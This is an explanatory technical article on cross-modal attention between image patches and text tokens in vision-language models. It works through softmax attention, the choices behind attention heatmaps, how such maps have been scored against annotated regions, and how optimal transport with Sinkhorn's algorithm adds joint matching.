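# Cross-modal attention between image patches and text tokens: what the weights do and do not show about correspondence

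## How a word attends to an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and some text and produces text, such as a caption or the answer to a question. It moves information between parts of its input by an operation called attention. For each word, the network computes a weight for every other item in the input, which sets how much information the word takes from that item. Attention from words to the image, or from the image to words, is called cross-modal attention. When a word attends to the image, each small square of the image has a weight between 0 and 1, so anyone can color the squares by weight and lay the result over the image. The highest weights for the word "dog" then seem to fall on the dog.

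Such heatmaps are common in research on VLMs. Chen, Tan and Shen note in *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) that most existing methods for checking whether language and image agree inside a model start from attention maps. These maps are easily read as showing which part of the image a word refers to, a relation known as correspondence. Judging whether they do requires knowing how the weights are computed, which takes a fairly short calculation.

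### Patches and tokens

Attention works on vectors (lists of numbers), so the model first turns both the image and the text into vectors. For images, most VLMs follow the method in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020). They cut the image into equal squares called patches, flatten each patch's pixels into one list, and multiply that list by a learned matrix to get the patch's vector. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches of P by P pixels, gives N = HW/P² patches. An image of 336 by 336 pixels with 14-pixel patches therefore gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches, each starting as 588 numbers (196 pixels times three color values). The model adds a learned vector for each position, because nothing else in the input records where a patch came from. A vision encoder, a stack of layers trained on images, then processes all the patches together.

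*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM that many later studies examine. The model uses an encoder of this kind at 336 pixels, and a small two-layer network converts each of the 576 vectors to the width of the language model's input vectors.

Newer models merge image patches before passing them to the language model. According to *ResVision* (2026), the encoder of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 starts from 16-pixel patches and merges each two-by-two block, so one vector in the language model covers 32 by 32 pixels. Google's Gemma 3 cuts an 896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 vectors, each covering 56 by 56 pixels, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. The merged square is the smallest unit in a heatmap of the language model's attention, because the model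 computes no weight for anything smaller.

A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a learned vector for each. A common word is usually one token, but a rare word such as "dachshund" may be split into several, each with its own attention weights.

### Scores, weights and the four-patch example

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the operation the form that nearly all these models use. Take one text token and a set of patches. The model multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get a query, q. It multiplies each patch's vector by two further learned matrices to get a key, k, and a value, v. The query and the keys serve only to fix the weights. The values hold the content that moves. For patch j:

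score_j = (q · k_j) / √d

weight_j = exp(score_j) / Σ_m exp(score_m)

output = Σ_j weight_j × v_j

Here q · k_j is the dot product (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors), d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the sums run over all the keys. The first line defines the attention score. The second line applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into attention weights.

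Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d, the dimension of the vectors. If the entries of q and k are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, as in the original Transformer, the standard deviation is 8, and dividing by 8 reduces it to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step, the softmax would put almost all the weight on one key and the gradients would be too small for the model to learn from.

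The softmax makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to 1. It also exaggerates differences. Suppose an image consists of just four patches, and the word "dog" has scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0 with them:

| Patch | Score | Exponential of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The exponentials add up to 26.52, and each weight is one exponential divided by that total. A score two points higher gives a weight more than seven times as large. Without the division by 8, the softmax inputs would have been the dot products themselves, 24, 8, 8 and 0, and patch 1 would have received all but about two ten-millionths of the weight.

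The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 13, 11, 11 and 10 give the same four weights, and so do scores of −7, −9, −9 and −10. A weight of 0.76 therefore shows that patch 1 scored well above the other three, but not whether any of the four was a good match.

The output for "dog" is 0.76 times patch 1's value vector plus small amounts of the other three. The layer multiplies this output by one more matrix and adds the result to the word's existing vector.

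The description so far covers one attention head. A layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and therefore its own weights for the same word and patches. Vaswani and colleagues used six layers of eight heads in the part of their model that generates text, giving 48 sets of weights from each output token to the input. Current models are much deeper. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, for example, has 36 layers. Each layer also works on the previous layer's output. By the middle of the network, the vector at the position of "dog" contains information from the words before it as well as from the image, and its query depends on both.

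### Separate layers or one shared sequence

Designers have put cross-modal attention in two places. The older approach gives it layers of its own. *ViLBERT* (2019), by Lu, Batra and colleagues, uses one stack of layers for the image and one for the text, and connects them at certain depths by swapping keys and values. In the text stack, the queries come from words and the keys from the image, and the image stack does the reverse. The image stack takes 10 to 36 regions boxed by an object detector instead of patches.

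*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) inserts new cross-attention layers between the layers of a frozen, pretrained language model. A learned factor that starts at zero scales the output of each new layer, so training begins with the language model's behavior unchanged. Queries come from the text, while keys and values come from 64 vectors into which a separate module condenses the image. These vectors have no fixed places in the image, so the attention weights cannot be overlaid directly on it as a heatmap. Other models with separate cross-attention layers use patches as keys. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of explanation methods, describes two of them, Align before Fuse and Plug-and-Play VQA, in which each head produces a table with one row per text token and one column per patch.

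The alternative is joint self-attention, in which patches and text tokens form a single sequence and every layer processes them the same way. LLaVA and the Qwen-VL series work this way. In Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) reports that most recent leading VLMs have moved to this design, although it uses more memory. The first Qwen-VL still compressed the image through a cross-attention module. Qwen2-VL replaced that module with the two-by-two merger that later versions kept (*Not All Error Yields to Scale*, 2026).

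In a separate cross-attention layer, the image supplies all the keys, so each word's weights over the image sum to 1, even for words like "the" and "of". In joint self-attention, the softmax runs over everything the token can attend to, so the patches get only part of the total. If we add one earlier text token with a score of 4 to the four-patch example, the exponentials sum to 81.12, the text token gets a weight of 0.67, and the patches get 0.25, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01.

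In real models, the image's share of a token's attention is often small, and it varies a great deal. *Buried in Textual Debt* (2026) defines this share as the sum of the token's weights over all image keys, averaged over the heads of a layer. If the weights were spread evenly over 576 patches and 60 text tokens, the share would be about 0.9. But *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024) found that in the deeper layers of the models it examined, the system prompt (the fixed instructions before the user's input) took 85 percent of the weight. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) followed eight newer VLMs as they wrote long answers. Averaged over layers and heads, the image's share peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined, while the share going to the model's own earlier output kept growing.

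Published results seem to conflict on which layers attend most to the image. *Look on Demand* (2026) reports that in LLaVA-1.6-7B the image holds most of the total weight only in the early layers. Sammani and Deligiannis found attention to the image strongest in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL. The two studies used different measures as well as different models. *Look on Demand* added up all the weight on the image, while Sammani and Deligiannis took the maximum over heads. A layer could easily have little total weight on the image and still contain one head with a lot.

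The two designs also differ in what a patch's key represents. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds under identical conditions in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*. In the shared sequence, patch vectors changed smoothly from layer to layer, much as text vectors do, because patches attend to one another there and each layer updates them. With separate layers, each layer made its own projection of the same encoder output, and the patches never interacted inside the language model. At layer 20 of LLaVA, "patch 1" therefore refers to a vector that the preceding layers have rewritten. In Qwen3-VL, features from three depths of the vision encoder also feed directly into the first three layers of the language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

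### Making a heatmap

Chen and colleagues describe the usual procedure for making an attention map when image patches and text tokens share one sequence. A researcher picks a text token, a layer and a head, takes the token's row from that head's table of weights, and keeps only the entries for patches, of which LLaVA-1.5 has 576. Arranging these weights in the 24 by 24 grid from which the patches came gives the attention map. Averaging over heads gives a single map. The researcher then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centers with intermediate values.

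Many people also renormalize, dividing the patch weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. In the example with the extra text token, this turns 0.25, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01 back into 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04. The patch weights keep their relative sizes, but the result no longer shows that two thirds of the weight went to text. A color scale that always paints the largest value red has the same effect.

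Several decisions sit behind the finished picture, and captions often leave them out:

- Which token. A phrase like "duck neck" has at least two tokens, and someone must select one or average them. The word may stand in the prompt or in the model's answer. For a word in the answer, the row at the word's own position belongs to the step that predicts the next token, and the step that produced the word lies one row earlier.
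- What came before. Models of this type block attention to later tokens by setting those scores to minus infinity, so a word that precedes the image has no weight on it at all. A word that follows the image has a query that depends on all the text in between. Chen and colleagues prove that changing the earlier text can change the map even when the image and the word stay the same.
- Which layer. Chen and colleagues generally use the last one. In *Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence* (2026), the researchers compared layers 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 of Qwen3.5 and drew their pictures from layer 20.
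- Which heads. Averaging can produce a pattern that no head has. If one head gives the four patches 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04 and another gives them 0.04, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.76, the average is 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40. (Picking out particular heads is a research subject of its own.)
- When to renormalize. Suppose one head puts 33 percent of its weight on the image and another puts 1 percent. Averaging first makes the map almost a copy of the former, and renormalizing each head first counts them equally.
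- What to subtract. Chen and colleagues take the maps of the two special markers next to the word, average them, subtract the result and set negative values to zero, on the theory that those markers pick up layout and no meaning.
- How to enlarge. Interpolation draws smooth contours around objects, but the model computed one number per cell, and in Gemma 3 a cell is 56 pixels wide.

Some models in the LLaVA family cut a large image into tiles, encode each tile separately, and also encode a reduced copy of the whole image. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes a configuration with up to five groups of patches and 2,880 patches in total. A dog in the image then appears twice among the keys, so anyone drawing an attention map has to combine the two sets of weights or drop one.

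These decisions can visibly change the map. When Chen and colleagues asked for the neck of a duck, a map from the answer side was strongest on the wing. Their own method works from the prompt side. On photographs with annotated object parts, it put 9.7 percent of the map's total inside the correct part, against 8.5 percent for the best of the earlier methods they tried on Qwen2-VL-7B. The gain is modest, and some of it may come from the method's cleanup of the map rather than its choice of token.

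Attention maps from image generators look much the same but are normalized differently, because the patch is the query and the softmax runs over the words.

### What CLIP computes instead

A different kind of heatmap comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, and a contrastive loss aligns their outputs (*Not All Attention Is Equal*, 2026). It was trained on 400 million image-text pairs to predict which image went with which text (Zong, Mac Aodha and Hospedales, *Self-Supervised Multimodal Learning*, 2023). The loss compares one vector for the whole image with one for the whole text.

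People draw a map by computing the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for each patch and the text vector. This is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it lies between −1 and 1. No word attends to any patch in this process, because the two encoders never exchange information and no query, key or value connects them.

An attention weight also depends on the scores of the other patches, whereas a cosine similarity depends only on one patch and the text. If a fifth patch with a score of 3 were added to the four-patch example, the weight of patch 1 would drop from 0.76 to 0.43, even though its own score had not changed. Its cosine similarity would stay the same as long as its vector did. Cosines can also be low for every patch at once, while the weights of a separate cross-attention layer must add up to 1.

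Attention weights and text-patch similarity scores are easy to confuse, partly because LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder, so LLaVA's attention map and CLIP's similarity map fall on the same 24 by 24 grid. A single model can also compute both. *See Only When Needed* (2026) describes a method for reducing invented details in VLM answers that takes the normalized dot product between the current text token and each patch and uses it to rescale the attention weights on the image.

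## What counts as a correct match between words and image regions

An attention map can be right or wrong only by a standard outside the map. When the question is what a word refers to, that standard is correspondence, which records only which words and regions belong together. It can be written as a table with one row per text token, one column per patch, and a 1 wherever the two match. If a dog fills patches 1 and 2 of the four-patch image and its collar lies in patch 2, the row for "dog" is 1, 1, 0, 0 and the row for "collar" is 0, 1, 0, 0, so matches need not be one-to-one. A word that refers to nothing in the image has a row of zeros, and a patch showing something the text doesn't mention, such as the sky, has a column of zeros.

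Attention weights cannot take this form because the softmax makes each word's row of weights sum to 1, so a row can never be all zeros. In a separate cross-attention layer, the ideal weights for "dog" in this image would be close to 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0. If the dog filled all four patches, the ideal would be 0.25 each. The weight on each correct patch therefore shrinks as the dog covers more patches, even though each match is still correct.

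*Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence* defines the correspondence between text and image as a set of pairs. Each pair has a text mask, which marks the characters that refer to one thing, and an image mask, which marks the pixels that show it. The text mask may have gaps, so if a caption mentions "a brown dog" and later calls it "it", one mask covers both expressions. Some mentions have no match in the image, and the caption may not mention every object in the image.

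### Hard cases

The definition gives a clear answer for "dog". Other expressions take more thought:

| Expression | Region it refers to | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | None by itself | Only the whole phrase, such as "the dog", refers to something |
| "two dogs" | Every patch that shows either dog | Annotators must decide whether to record one region or two |
| "left of" | None | It relates two regions and has none of its own |
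| "no cat" | None | The phrase is true because there is nothing to match |
| "running" | At most the runner | The action has no pixels apart from the runner's |
| "kitchen" | The whole image | Every patch is part of the referent |

A phrase like "no cat" is especially hard to assess with an attention map because, if the phrase is true, no image region matches "cat". A separate cross-attention layer must still distribute all the weight for "cat" over the image. If a dog is the closest thing to a cat, most of the weight may land on the dog, and the map will look like a confident match. When image and text tokens share one sequence, the weight can go to text tokens instead, but a map renormalized over the image patches will not show this.

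Researchers who score attention maps mostly avoid words without a clear referent. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, scored only noun phrases because they thought maps for determiners and prepositions might be ambiguous and meaningless. For a phrase such as "a group of people", they took the best score of any of its words, so a poor map for "of" did not count against the model. When they trained a model toward correct maps, they set no target for words like "a" and "is", and they spread the target evenly over the whole image for scene words like "kitchen". These choices are reasonable, but they limit the scores to words with a clear referent.

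Plurals are harder to avoid, since counting depends on them. In *Understanding Attention for Vision-and-Language Tasks*, Cao, Han and colleagues (2022) compared several formulas for the attention score in a model that answers questions about synthetic images of 3D shapes. On questions about one or two objects, the best and worst formulas were within 0.3 percentage points of each other. The difference was larger on counting questions (92.0 against 89.4 percent) and on questions that compare two counts (97.8 against 90.1 percent). Cao and colleagues concluded that the better formula learns more accurate alignment between words and regions, but they relied on answer accuracy and a few example maps, and did not compare the weights with object masks. Their results show that questions about several objects are more sensitive to the formula, but not whether the weights landed on the right objects.

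### Soft alignment in translation and captioning

The habit of reading attention weights as matches comes from machine translation, where a word alignment records which source words each translated word comes from. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, built a network that computes weights over the whole source sentence for each word it generates. The training data paired sentences with their translations but included no word alignments. They proposed treating each weight as the probability that the new word is "aligned to, or translated from" a given source word, and called the result a soft alignment. They did not test this interpretation against known alignments.

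"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" uses four plots of attention weights as evidence, each for an English sentence translated into French. One sentence was chosen arbitrarily, and the other three were drawn at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words. Most of the weight lay along the diagonal. Where the two languages order words differently, as in "European Economic Area" and "zone économique européenne", the weights followed the change of order. The paper concludes that the alignments agree well with intuition.

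A source word can get attention weight because it helps to choose the output word, even when the output word is not its translation. In one example from Bahdanau and colleagues, the model translated "the man" as "l' homme". A conventional alignment pairs "the" with "l'", but choosing among "le", "la", "les" and "l'" requires knowing the next word, so the model also put weight on "man". Bahdanau and colleagues rightly counted this as an advantage for translation.

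In *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), Xu, Ba and colleagues applied the idea to image captions. Their model divided the image into 14 by 14 locations and computed a weight for each of the 196 locations before writing each word. They interpreted the weights differently in two versions of the model. In the "hard" version, which samples one location at each step, a weight is the probability that the location is the right place to focus for producing the next word. In the "soft" version, which averages over all locations, a weight is the location's relative importance in the average. Attention in today's VLMs resembles the soft version. Neither interpretation is defined in terms of what the word refers to. Xu and colleagues also made the stronger claim that the model learns alignments that "correspond very strongly with human intuition". They supported it with example pictures, and their numerical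 results measured only caption quality.

It soon became standard to describe attention as alignment. *A Character-Level Decoder without Explicit Segmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes the attention step as computing an "alignment probability". *Character-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) had already noted that attention lacks constraints that older alignment models had, such as symmetry between the two languages.

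### Plausible and faithful

Xu and colleagues also used their maps to get a sense of why the model made mistakes. For that purpose, a map has to show what the model relied on, which may differ from what the word refers to. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for keeping plausibility and faithfulness apart. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A plausible attention map therefore agrees with where people say the referent is, while a faithful one shows what the output depended on. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, whether or not the model was correct.

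A map can be plausible without being faithful, and the reverse. Suppose a VLM is given a photograph of a dog in a park with a frisbee in its mouth, and it answers "a frisbee" when asked what the dog is holding. A map that peaks on the frisbee is plausible. But if the model still answers "a frisbee" after someone paints the frisbee out, because dogs in parks often hold frisbees in its training data, the map is not faithful. Few people would accept a map that peaks on the grass as showing what "frisbee" refers to. But that map is faithful if painting out the grass changes the answer to "a stick" and painting out the frisbee changes nothing.

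Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose heatmaps are useful but misleading. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users will judge the answers better because the plausible heatmaps accompany correct answers, but the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in some settings, such as when a judge relies on a prediction that someone will reoffend.

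Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not use human judgments or human-made labels to evaluate faithfulness, because these measure plausibility. People do not know what the model relied on, and a label records what the model should have relied on. When a model gets an answer wrong for a bad reason, a faithful map may well disagree with the label. Comparing a map with an annotated region therefore tests plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some inputs.

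### Three ways to score a map

Researchers mostly use three measures to compare a map with a known region. The pointing game counts a map as correct if the patch with the highest weight lies inside the region. The share of weight inside the mask is the sum of the weights of all patches in the region. To compute intersection over union (IoU), researchers select a set of patches, usually those with the highest weights, and divide the number of patches in both the set and the region by the number in at least one of them.

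Take an image of nine patches in which a dog fills patches 1 to 3, and two maps for the word "dog", each with weights that sum to 1:

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the mask | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Map A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Map B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

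The pointing game favors map A, while IoU and the share of weight inside the mask favor map B. Map A passes the pointing game because its highest weight is on patch 1, inside the mask, and map B fails because its highest weight is on patch 4, outside it. Map B has 0.63 of its weight inside the mask, and map A has only 0.40. IoU here compares the mask, which contains three patches, with the top three patches of each map. Map A's are 1, 4 and 5. Only patch 1 is in the mask, and the mask and the top three together cover five patches, so the IoU is 0.20. Map B's are 4, 1 and 2. Two of these are in the mask, and together the sets cover four patches, so the IoU is 0.50.

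Any such score needs a baseline. A uniform map would have a third of its weight inside this mask, so map A's 0.40 is barely better than uniform. Three patches picked at random would have an average IoU of 0.23, so map A does slightly worse than chance on that measure. The share inside the mask depends heavily on the size of the region, so nearly any map scores high when the referent fills most of the image. When image and text tokens share one sequence and the weights on the patches are not renormalized, a low share may only mean that most of the weight went to text.

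All three measures take the phrase as given and score only the image side of the match. *Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence* also scores models on finding the phrases. It counts a prediction as correct only if the text mask and the image mask each have an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true ones. An attention map makes no such prediction because it does not separate words that refer to something from other words.

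### Early checks

Translation researchers first tested whether attention weights show word alignment by comparing them with the output of older alignment programs. Koehn and Knowles (2017) examined six translation directions in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*. Their reference was the output of fast-align, a statistical program, so it was also an estimate. Their match score applies the pointing game to words by checking whether the source word with the most weight is the one fast-align chose. They also computed the share of weight on the aligned words. They ignored output words that fast-align left unaligned, and when it matched an output word to n source words, they checked the n highest weights.

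In five of the translation directions, the match score was between 72.5 and 78.0 percent and the share of weight was between 59.7 and 65.0 percent. From German to English, the two scores were 14.9 and 16.0 percent. In the example Koehn and Knowles drew, every alignment appeared to be off by one word. They saw a similarly large mismatch under other data conditions, so it was probably not a fluke of one training run. They knew of no intuitive explanation, and the translations were still good. One possibility is that the neighboring word's vector already held the needed information, since each word's vector in these networks draws on the whole sentence.

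Later work on translation found that attention and alignment differ more generally. According to *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017), this is partly because attention also goes to context words that influence the translation, and the pattern depends on the type of word the model is generating. In *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (2019), Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero added to a Transformer a layer that could attend only to the encoded source sentence, then adjusted its attention by gradient descent to better predict each target word. The resulting alignments were far better than those read directly from the attention weights, and comparable to those of Giza++, an established alignment program. So the network contained information about correct alignments that its ordinary attention weights showed poorly.

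Attention weights that align words poorly, and so are not plausible, may still be faithful. The tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) cites a paper whose title includes the claim that attention weights in Transformer translation "fail aligning words between sequences but largely explain model predictions".

For images, the first comparisons used people. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed online workers a blurred image with a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen only the parts someone would need to answer it. As a check, other people then answered from the partly sharpened images. They got 78.7 percent right, against 80.0 percent with the original images, so the sharpened regions held nearly everything needed. Das and colleagues ranked the locations in each human map and each model map by weight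 and computed the correlation between the rankings:

| Compared with human maps | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Random map | 0.000 |
| Attention maps of two question-answering models | 0.246 to 0.264 |
| Prediction of where people look without a question | 0.497 |
| Another person's map | 0.623 |

A map that did not depend on the question thus agreed with people nearly twice as well as the models' attention did. Much of that agreement came from people's tendency to look at the center. When Das and colleagues removed the human maps that correlated positively with a simple central blob, the question-free map's agreement with the remaining maps fell to −0.063. The best model map's agreement fell to 0.114, which is low.

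These human maps are also an imperfect test of correspondence, because they record what people needed to answer a whole question, which may include more than the referent of any one word. Das and colleagues point out that a map can be sufficient without being minimal. If the question is what animal is in the picture, any region that includes the cat is sufficient.

Liu and colleagues tested correspondence more directly. They used the captioning model of Xu and colleagues and a dataset in which annotators had drawn boxes around the things that noun phrases referred to, and defined "attention correctness" as the share of attention weight inside the box. They made the model produce the human captions and scored 14,566 noun phrases, which averaged 0.384, compared with 0.321 for a uniform map. Training the model with correct maps as targets raised the average to 0.433. When the model wrote its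 own captions, it scored 0.520 without that training, compared with 0.400 for a uniform map, but this covered only the 909 phrases that exactly matched a phrase in a human caption.

Scores depended heavily on box size. In the model's own captions, the untrained maps scored 0.812 on large boxes, where a uniform map scores 0.736, and 0.248 on small boxes, where a uniform map scores 0.120. The small-box score is about twice the uniform score, so it is better evidence that the weights depended on the word, even though about three quarters of the weight fell outside the referent.

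### Attention before and after training on correspondence

These early models had one or a few attention maps and used recurrent or convolutional networks. For a current VLM, the most detailed figures come from *Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence*, published in August 2026. The researchers started from the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and measured how well its attention overlapped with the annotated masks of phrases in three sets of captioned images. They averaged the weights over all heads and over each phrase's tokens. They then computed IoU, with as many patches selected as the mask covered, and the pointing game score, which they call top-1 hit rate.

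The paper compares the original Qwen3.5, a version fine-tuned to write out the matching phrases and the outlines of their regions as text, and its own model, ConCor-1. ConCor-1 adds 385 learned vectors to the input. Each stands for a possible match, and small networks turn it into a text mask, an image mask and a score for whether the match is real.

| Layer | IoU: original | IoU: fine-tuned | IoU: ConCor-1 | Hit rate: original | Hit rate: fine-tuned | Hit rate: ConCor-1 |
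|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.75 |

In the original model, the patch with the highest weight lay outside the phrase's region more than half the time at every layer measured. An IoU of 0.21 means that roughly a third of the selected patches were in the right place. The comparison includes no random or uniform map, so it is hard to tell how far above chance these results are. Averaging over heads may also hide individual heads that do much better.

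The most surprising result came from the fine-tuned model. Although it was trained only to match phrases to regions, by layer 20 its attention matched the regions less well than the original model's did. It had still learned a good deal of the task. On long captions, its F1 score for complete matches (which combines the share of its predictions that were correct with the share of true matches it found) was 59.9 out of 100. Its attention at layer 20 was also more concentrated than the original's, with a normalized entropy of 0.63 against 0.73, so here more concentrated attention went with poorer matching. A model could therefore match phrases to regions reasonably well without showing the matches in its averaged attention.

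ConCor-1's attention matched much better, with about three quarters of the highest weights inside the region at layer 20. Its training objective is probably a large part of the reason, but the measured layers also let tokens attend to later ones, so patches can take in information from the caption. When the researchers tested this change separately, the F1 score for complete matches rose only from 49.3 to 51.3, but they did not report its effect on the maps. Some of the training data also came from the same image collections as the test data.

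Even ConCor-1's attention was less accurate than the image masks the model predicted. The masks had an average IoU of 0.69 to 0.89 on the three sets, compared with 0.57 for its best attention layer, though the two figures are computed slightly differently.

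## Scoring each pair alone, and what joint matching adds

After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 had learned to match phrases with regions, but its averaged attention matched them less well than before. The attention formula may be part of the reason that attention weights make poor matches. Matching a caption to an image involves all the words and regions at once. For example, if the cat is the animal on the left, the dog is probably the one on the right. But the attention formula compares one word with one patch, and the softmax then distributes each word's weight without considering the other words in the caption.

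### What the formula leaves out

The score of word i with patch j is (q_i · k_j) / √d. Changing the other words or patches affects this score only if it changes q_i or k_j. The softmax then normalizes word i's scores across all patches, so a higher score for one patch lowers the weights of the others.

If a caption has M words and the image has N patches, the weights form an M × N table with one row per word. The softmax normalizes each row separately, so different words don't compete for patches. The row for "dog" doesn't depend on the scores of "cat" with the patches. When image and text share one sequence, "dog" may put weight on an earlier token "cat", but that weight doesn't depend on which patches "cat" attends to.

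Several properties of a real match therefore have nothing in the formula to enforce them:

- A patch can serve any number of words. The columns have no fixed total, so five nouns can all have their highest weight on one patch while other patches get almost nothing.
- A word with no referent still has to put its weight somewhere, as "cat" does in "no cat".
- Neighboring patches need not go together. The softmax treats the patches as an unordered set, so it makes no difference whether two patches with weights of 0.5 are adjacent or in opposite corners. Position matters only so far as the vectors encode it.
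- Relations between words need not hold between regions. For "the book on the desk", the weight for "book" can land on a book that lies on the floor.

A small example shows what this can do to a map. Suppose an image has two patches, with a cat in A and a dog in B, and the animal in A is sharper, so both words score well with it:

| Score | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 2 | 1 |
| "cat" | 2 | 0 |

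The softmax gives "dog" weights of 0.73 on A and 0.27 on B, and "cat" weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Both words have their highest weight on A, so a reader of the two maps would conclude that they refer to the same animal. But if the words refer to different patches, the scores favor matching "dog" with B and "cat" with A, for a total of 3, over the reverse, for a total of 2. The softmax doesn't make this comparison because it never adds scores across words.

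If the weights on each patch must also sum to 1, as each word's weights already do, the weights for "dog" become 0.38 on A and 0.62 on B, and those for "cat" become 0.62 on A and 0.38 on B. The scores are unchanged, but each word now has its highest weight on the right animal.

### From softmax to optimal transport

These new weights come from a standard optimization problem, and the softmax solves a version of the same problem with fewer constraints. Take one word with scores s_j, and choose its weights w_j to make the following as large as possible:

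Σ_j w_j s_j − ε Σ_j w_j log w_j, where Σ_j w_j = 1

The first sum is the expected score of a patch drawn at random according to the weights. The remaining term is ε times the entropy, which is largest when the weights are equal. For "dog" with ε = 1, putting all the weight on A gives 2 + 0 = 2. An even split gives 1.50 + 0.69 = 2.19, and the softmax weights give 1.73 + 0.58 = 2.31.

To show that nothing does better, attach a multiplier λ to the constraint and set the derivative for each weight to zero:

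s_j − ε (log w_j + 1) − λ = 0

Solving for w_j gives exp(s_j / ε) times a constant that is the same for every patch. Since the weights must sum to 1, the constant is one divided by the sum of the exponentials. With ε = 1, the weights are the softmax of the scores.

For a whole caption, let T_ij be the weight of word i on patch j, and add up the same quantity over all the words. If the only constraints are that each row sums to 1, no constraint involves two words. The problem then splits into M separate problems, one per word, and the softmax solves each of them. To connect the words, also fix the total of each column:

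Σ_i T_ij = b_j for every patch j

The result is called entropic optimal transport. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Image-Text Matching with Optimal Partial Transport*, trace optimal transport to an 18th-century problem of the mathematician Monge, which asks how to move a heap of sand into a pile of a given shape with the least effort. Here the words hold the sand, the patches are the places where it must end up, and the cost of moving sand from a word to a patch is the negative of their score. The table T is called the transport plan. The same use of multipliers gives its form:

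T_ij = u_i × exp(s_ij / ε) × v_j

Each word has a factor u_i and each patch a factor v_j. In the softmax, every v_j equals 1. When the column totals are fixed, a patch that would receive too much weight gets a smaller factor, which lowers its weight for every word. In the example, the factor for A is about 0.22 times the factor for B.

No simple formula gives the factors in general, but Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them by repeating two steps. It divides each row by its sum and multiplies by the required row total, then does the same for each column. Starting from the exponentials of the scores, with all totals equal to 1:

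| Step | "dog" on A | "dog" on B | "cat" on A | "cat" on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Columns | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Rows | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Columns | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Rows | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The first step of Sinkhorn's algorithm is the ordinary softmax, so attention weights are what the algorithm produces when it stops after half a round. The highest weight for "dog" moves to B at the next step. The algorithm takes little compute, and Pan and colleagues run at most three rounds.

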